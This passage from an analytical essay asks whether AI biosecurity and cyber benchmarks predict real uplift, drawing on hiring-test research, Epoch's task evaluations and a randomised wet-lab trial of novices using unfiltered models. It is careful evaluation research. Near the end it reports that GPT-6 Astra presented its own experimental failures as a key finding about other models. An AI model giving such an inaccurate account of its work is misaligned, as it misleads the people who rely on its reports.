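A common objection is that written tests can't measure hands-on skill, though Brent and McKelvey dispute how much that skill matters. Ho and Berg accept that only physical trials could fully answer the objection, but they suspect sceptics overstate the problem. Virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles, and some of the unwritten knowledge that laboratory work requires isn't physical.

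Another objection is that existing evaluations cover the acquisition of a laboratory marginally at best, as Ho and Berg found. This matters because a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed, though some attackers might already have access to one. Li and colleagues defended WMDP's focus on knowledge partly by arguing that automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and that some knowledge can help people get around shortages. The first argument is a prediction, and the second is a reason to test knowledge about acquisition specifically.

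The benchmarks also provide little information about organisational problems, such as those that delayed the Soviet plant Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because a model can answer separate questions without having to coordinate people or adapt work to a new site.

Because of these gaps, benchmark scores can overstate or understate the danger. High scores overstate it if the omitted work is hard and AI can't help with it, while a model with low scores may be more dangerous than it looks if AI can help with that work.

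### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a SecureBio researcher accepts much of this criticism and agrees that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. The reply is that tests should be compared with the other evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical arguments | They seldom convince sceptics |
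| 2 | Tests of models on a computer | They may not reflect the real obstacles |
| 3 | Studies of people working in real laboratories with and without AI | They cost millions of dollars and are too slow to repeat for every model |
| 4 | Actual attacks or near misses | The evidence comes too late, and AI's part may be hard to prove |

Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. This is a strong reason to track progress with benchmarks between laboratory studies. But low cost doesn't show that any particular benchmark covers the right work, and evaluators could run a cheap benchmark for years without noticing that it tests the wrong tasks.

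SecureBio also argues that a low score can help rule out a danger if the testers got the model to do its best. Ho and Berg and Li and colleagues agree that low scores are reassuring. But the best models now outscore every expert tested on VCT, so their VCT scores can't provide this reassurance. For those models, a developer would need a harder test or evidence that some other step stops them from being useful.

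SecureBio's most promising proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Researchers would read the conversations from a laboratory study to find where a model's advice helped or misled someone, then check whether benchmark questions about the same method distinguish the helpful models from the unhelpful ones. If so, testers could use those questions to estimate each new model's effect without repeating the whole study. The conversations would also show which problems people ran into. Benchmark writers have mostly had to guess what those problems are.

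## Whether matching test content to work predicts performance

Test writers study a job before they test for it because they expect a test that resembles the work to predict who will do it well. But some psychologists think a hiring test's resemblance to the job has almost no effect on how well it predicts performance. If the same is true of AI systems, the gaps in cyber and biology benchmarks may matter less than they seem to.

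### Why resemblance may not matter

In *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, the psychologist Kevin Murphy (2009) argued that there is little evidence that matching a test's content to a job makes the test better at predicting performance. He attributed this to positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others. An employer who replaces a well-matched set of tests with a poorly matched one will therefore rank applicants in much the same order.

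Suppose an employer has ten tests, five that resemble the job and five that don't, and adds up each applicant's scores on each set. If every pair of tests correlates at r, and scores on all the tests are equally spread out, two sets of k tests have totals that correlate at:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five tests in each set and r = 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.83, even though the sets share no tests. With r = 0.1, they correlate at only 0.36, so the employer's choice of set matters a lot.

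*Positive Manifold Limits the Relevance of Content-Matching Strategies* (2009), which Murphy wrote with two colleagues, extended the argument from cognitive tests to interviews, tests of physical coordination, work samples and other methods. When all available tests correlate positively with one another and with job performance, almost any combination of them predicts that performance about equally well.

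Murphy still saw value in comparing tests with jobs. A test that looks like the job is easier to defend in court and more acceptable to applicants, and the comparison makes it clear how the employer developed the test. But Murphy considered these benefits separate from validity.

### Work samples against general tests

Work-sample tests are a good check on Murphy's argument because applicants do part of the job, such as repairing an engine. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring methods and found that work samples predicted job performance best. Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland re-examined the work-sample studies in 2005 and found a much lower correlation with performance, 0.33.

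Paul Sackett and colleagues then revised the estimates for many methods in 2022. Employers see the job performance only of people they hire, which usually makes a test look less predictive than it is. Researchers correct for this, and Sackett and colleagues argued that they had often corrected too much. These are the estimated correlations with job performance for four common methods:

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
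|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.33 means that work-sample scores account for about 11% of the variation in performance. In both reviews, work samples predict performance only slightly better than general mental ability tests, which supports Murphy's argument because those tests don't resemble any particular job.

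The results for job knowledge tests are less favourable to the argument. These tests cover the content of the job, and in the newer review they predict performance noticeably better than general ability tests do. In a 1993 meta-analysis, Dye, Reck and McDaniel also found that job knowledge tests predict performance better when their content is closer to the job. Matching test content to the job seems to make some difference, at least for tests of knowledge.

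### The replies to Murphy

Twelve papers responded to Murphy's article. In *“Content” Still Belongs With “Validity”*, Richard Tonowski accepted that the main point was important but argued that Murphy's distinction between a test's validity and its relation to the job doesn't fit how psychologists and lawyers usually use those terms. He also argued that content matters for construct validity, and that some testing strategies depend on tests with different content measuring different things.

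Murphy's argument works best when everyone in the comparison already has the basic skills the job requires. A general reasoning test might predict which of several Spanish speakers will become the best interpreter, but the employer still has to find out whether an applicant speaks Spanish.

In the rejoinder *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?* (2009), Murphy agreed that research on content-based methods was still needed, partly because employers use them often. Murphy also noted that "content validity" has many meanings, so some of the disagreement is about which conclusion the evidence is supposed to support.

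### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. David Ilić (2023) analysed two public leaderboards, the larger with 1,232 language models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also supports a strong common factor, since 1–3% of the questions in eight benchmarks were enough to predict models' performance.

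These correlations arise partly because a leaderboard mixes small old models with large new ones, which are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. The leaderboard correlations may also be much weaker among the few leading models that developers and governments worry about most.

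Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164, and Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Gaps this small may not last; in October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable's overall score as 166.

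Models differ more on narrower tests. On CritBench's live-device tasks and BioLP-bench, for example, models that had nearly tied on other measures got very different scores.

A benchmark with large gaps in its coverage can probably distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it is less useful for comparing two leading models or estimating how well one of them does something the benchmark omits.

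Even if there were a strong common factor, test scores might not show whether a model can do something dangerous at all, which is what an AI developer wants to know. An employer with one vacancy only wants to know which applicant is best. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a written test and help novices complete a laboratory task 2%, 3% and 4% of the time. The written scores correlate perfectly with laboratory success but are far higher than the actual success rates. Developers can convert written scores into laboratory success rates only if someone has measured both.

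### Two models with nearly the same index score

Epoch has matched test content to its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and scored the results against the standards it sets for employees. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models' index scores were also close, so the index was a fair guide to how they compared in that round.

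In November, Kelly Hong tested newer versions of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). They roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

The gap may depend on only a few tasks. With 11 tasks, two on which one model scored 100% and the other zero would be enough to produce a 17-point difference in the average. The tasks also come from a single research organisation and have little to do with weapons or hacking. Still, the index did not reflect a large difference between two leading models on work that Epoch knows well, even though it combines many benchmarks.

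The scores also don't show how much of the work AI can do. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping it keeps the test difficult, but the remaining tasks are no longer a representative sample of Epoch's work.

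### A trial in a real laboratory

The closest equivalent for biology is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of the 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, 77 had access to AI models and the internet and 76 had the internet alone. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

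The participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no laboratory instruction. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

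The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production:

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |

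P is the chance of an advantage at least this large for the AI group if the models made no difference. The interval for the main outcome runs from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even a small increase in the number of people who can produce a virus could matter, so this result is not very reassuring.

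Hong and colleagues then combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But the detailed records also suggest that the models helped a little. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people finished in the AI group than in the other group, and the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

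### Written scores and laboratory results

The same models did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had scored about twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Someone who knew only those scores might have expected a novice with o3 to do much better than a novice with a search engine.

AI helps novices much more on written tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That whole interval lies above the laboratory study's interval for a typical task, though the two studies measured success differently.

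Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants' conversations support this. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, so although the AI group first requested materials sooner, its requests were correct about as often as the other group's. The second is that participants may have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

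The trial also gives some support to Murphy's view of human tests. In the internet-only group, people with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, although such a test doesn't resemble laboratory work. Prior experience with biology didn't predict success, perhaps because the researchers had excluded anyone with much of it. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are only suggestive.

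This is the best criterion evidence available for biology benchmarks, but it can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores help more in the laboratory. Participants could switch between models, so the trial measured the effect of having access to all of them. To find the correlates of uplift that SecureBio wants, researchers would have to give each group a model with a different score. With about 75 people per group, a trial of four models and a control group would need around 375 participants, and possibly many more if completion rates stayed this low.

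The results are also about models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues themselves caution against treating them as an estimate of the worst case.

### Routes that no task list contains

Murphy's argument depends on all the test-takers doing the job in roughly the same way. An AI system may do it differently, and a list of what people do could then omit the steps that lead it to the harmful result.

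Some tasks are on lists of human work only because of human limits. The military cyber roles that NIST removed from the NICE Framework included translating foreign-language material, but a model that can read the language may never need a translation. In that case, a test that gave translation a large share of its content would measure something the attack no longer required.

A model may also replace a skill with a large number of attempts. Suppose one approach in 1,000 works, and experts are valuable because they can tell which ones are promising. A person who tries ten approaches at random has a 1% chance of finding one that works, while a model that tries 5,000 at random has more than a 99% chance. This could work against software that the attacker can copy and test privately, but it is much less practical when each attempt takes a week in a laboratory. Evaluators who treat poor judgment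 as the bottleneck therefore need to consider how many attempts the model could make.

Test rules can also exclude routes that are available in practice. Active Site blocked email and messaging, but outside a trial, a novice could pay someone to teach them basic laboratory technique. The novice might also use automated equipment.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by setting a goal and leaving the method open, as the AI Security Institute did with the Zero Energy network. A model that found an unexpected way in would still succeed. Testers don't have this option for biological weapons.

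### From separate tasks to the whole

Even if a benchmark includes every task in a project, the chance of completing the project depends on how failures at the tasks are related. Suppose a project has five tasks, and a person with a model's help succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Independence is often a poor assumption, and the same five scores are compatible with very different results:

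| How failures are distributed | Chance of completing all five tasks |
|---|---|
| Independently across tasks | 33% |
| All in the same 20% of attempts, which fail at everything | 80% |
| One in every attempt, equally often at each task | 0% |

The chance can be higher than 33% because the same abilities help with several tasks. A careful user who catches the model's mistakes in one task will probably catch them in the next. The chance can be lower if a choice that makes one task easier makes another harder, or if time spent on an early task leaves too little for the rest.

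Testers also usually start each task with correct materials, whereas in a real project each task starts with whatever the last one produced. If small flaws from earlier tasks lowered the success rate to 60% for the last four, the chance of completing all five would be 0.8 × 0.6⁴, or about 10%. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a mistake that carried over in this way. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other AI models, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

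Retries have the opposite effect. With three independent attempts at each task, a person would succeed at each task 99.2% of the time and at all five about 96% of the time. But they would need to notice each failure, and Astra didn't detect its own failures.

Models score much lower on tests that require complete projects a client would accept. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the benchmark's release produced work at least as good as a paid professional's on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, with better software around the model. On GDPval, which uses shorter, self-contained tasks, an earlier model had already reached about 74%. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of work,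 so project size may explain only part of the gap.

Uplift doesn't multiply across tasks either. If AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of the three core laboratory tasks, and the tasks were independent, novices would be almost 2.9 times as likely to complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 times, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The clearest improvement was in cell culture, which more than half of the novices completed without AI. On the cloning task, where the models often gave wrong answers, slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.
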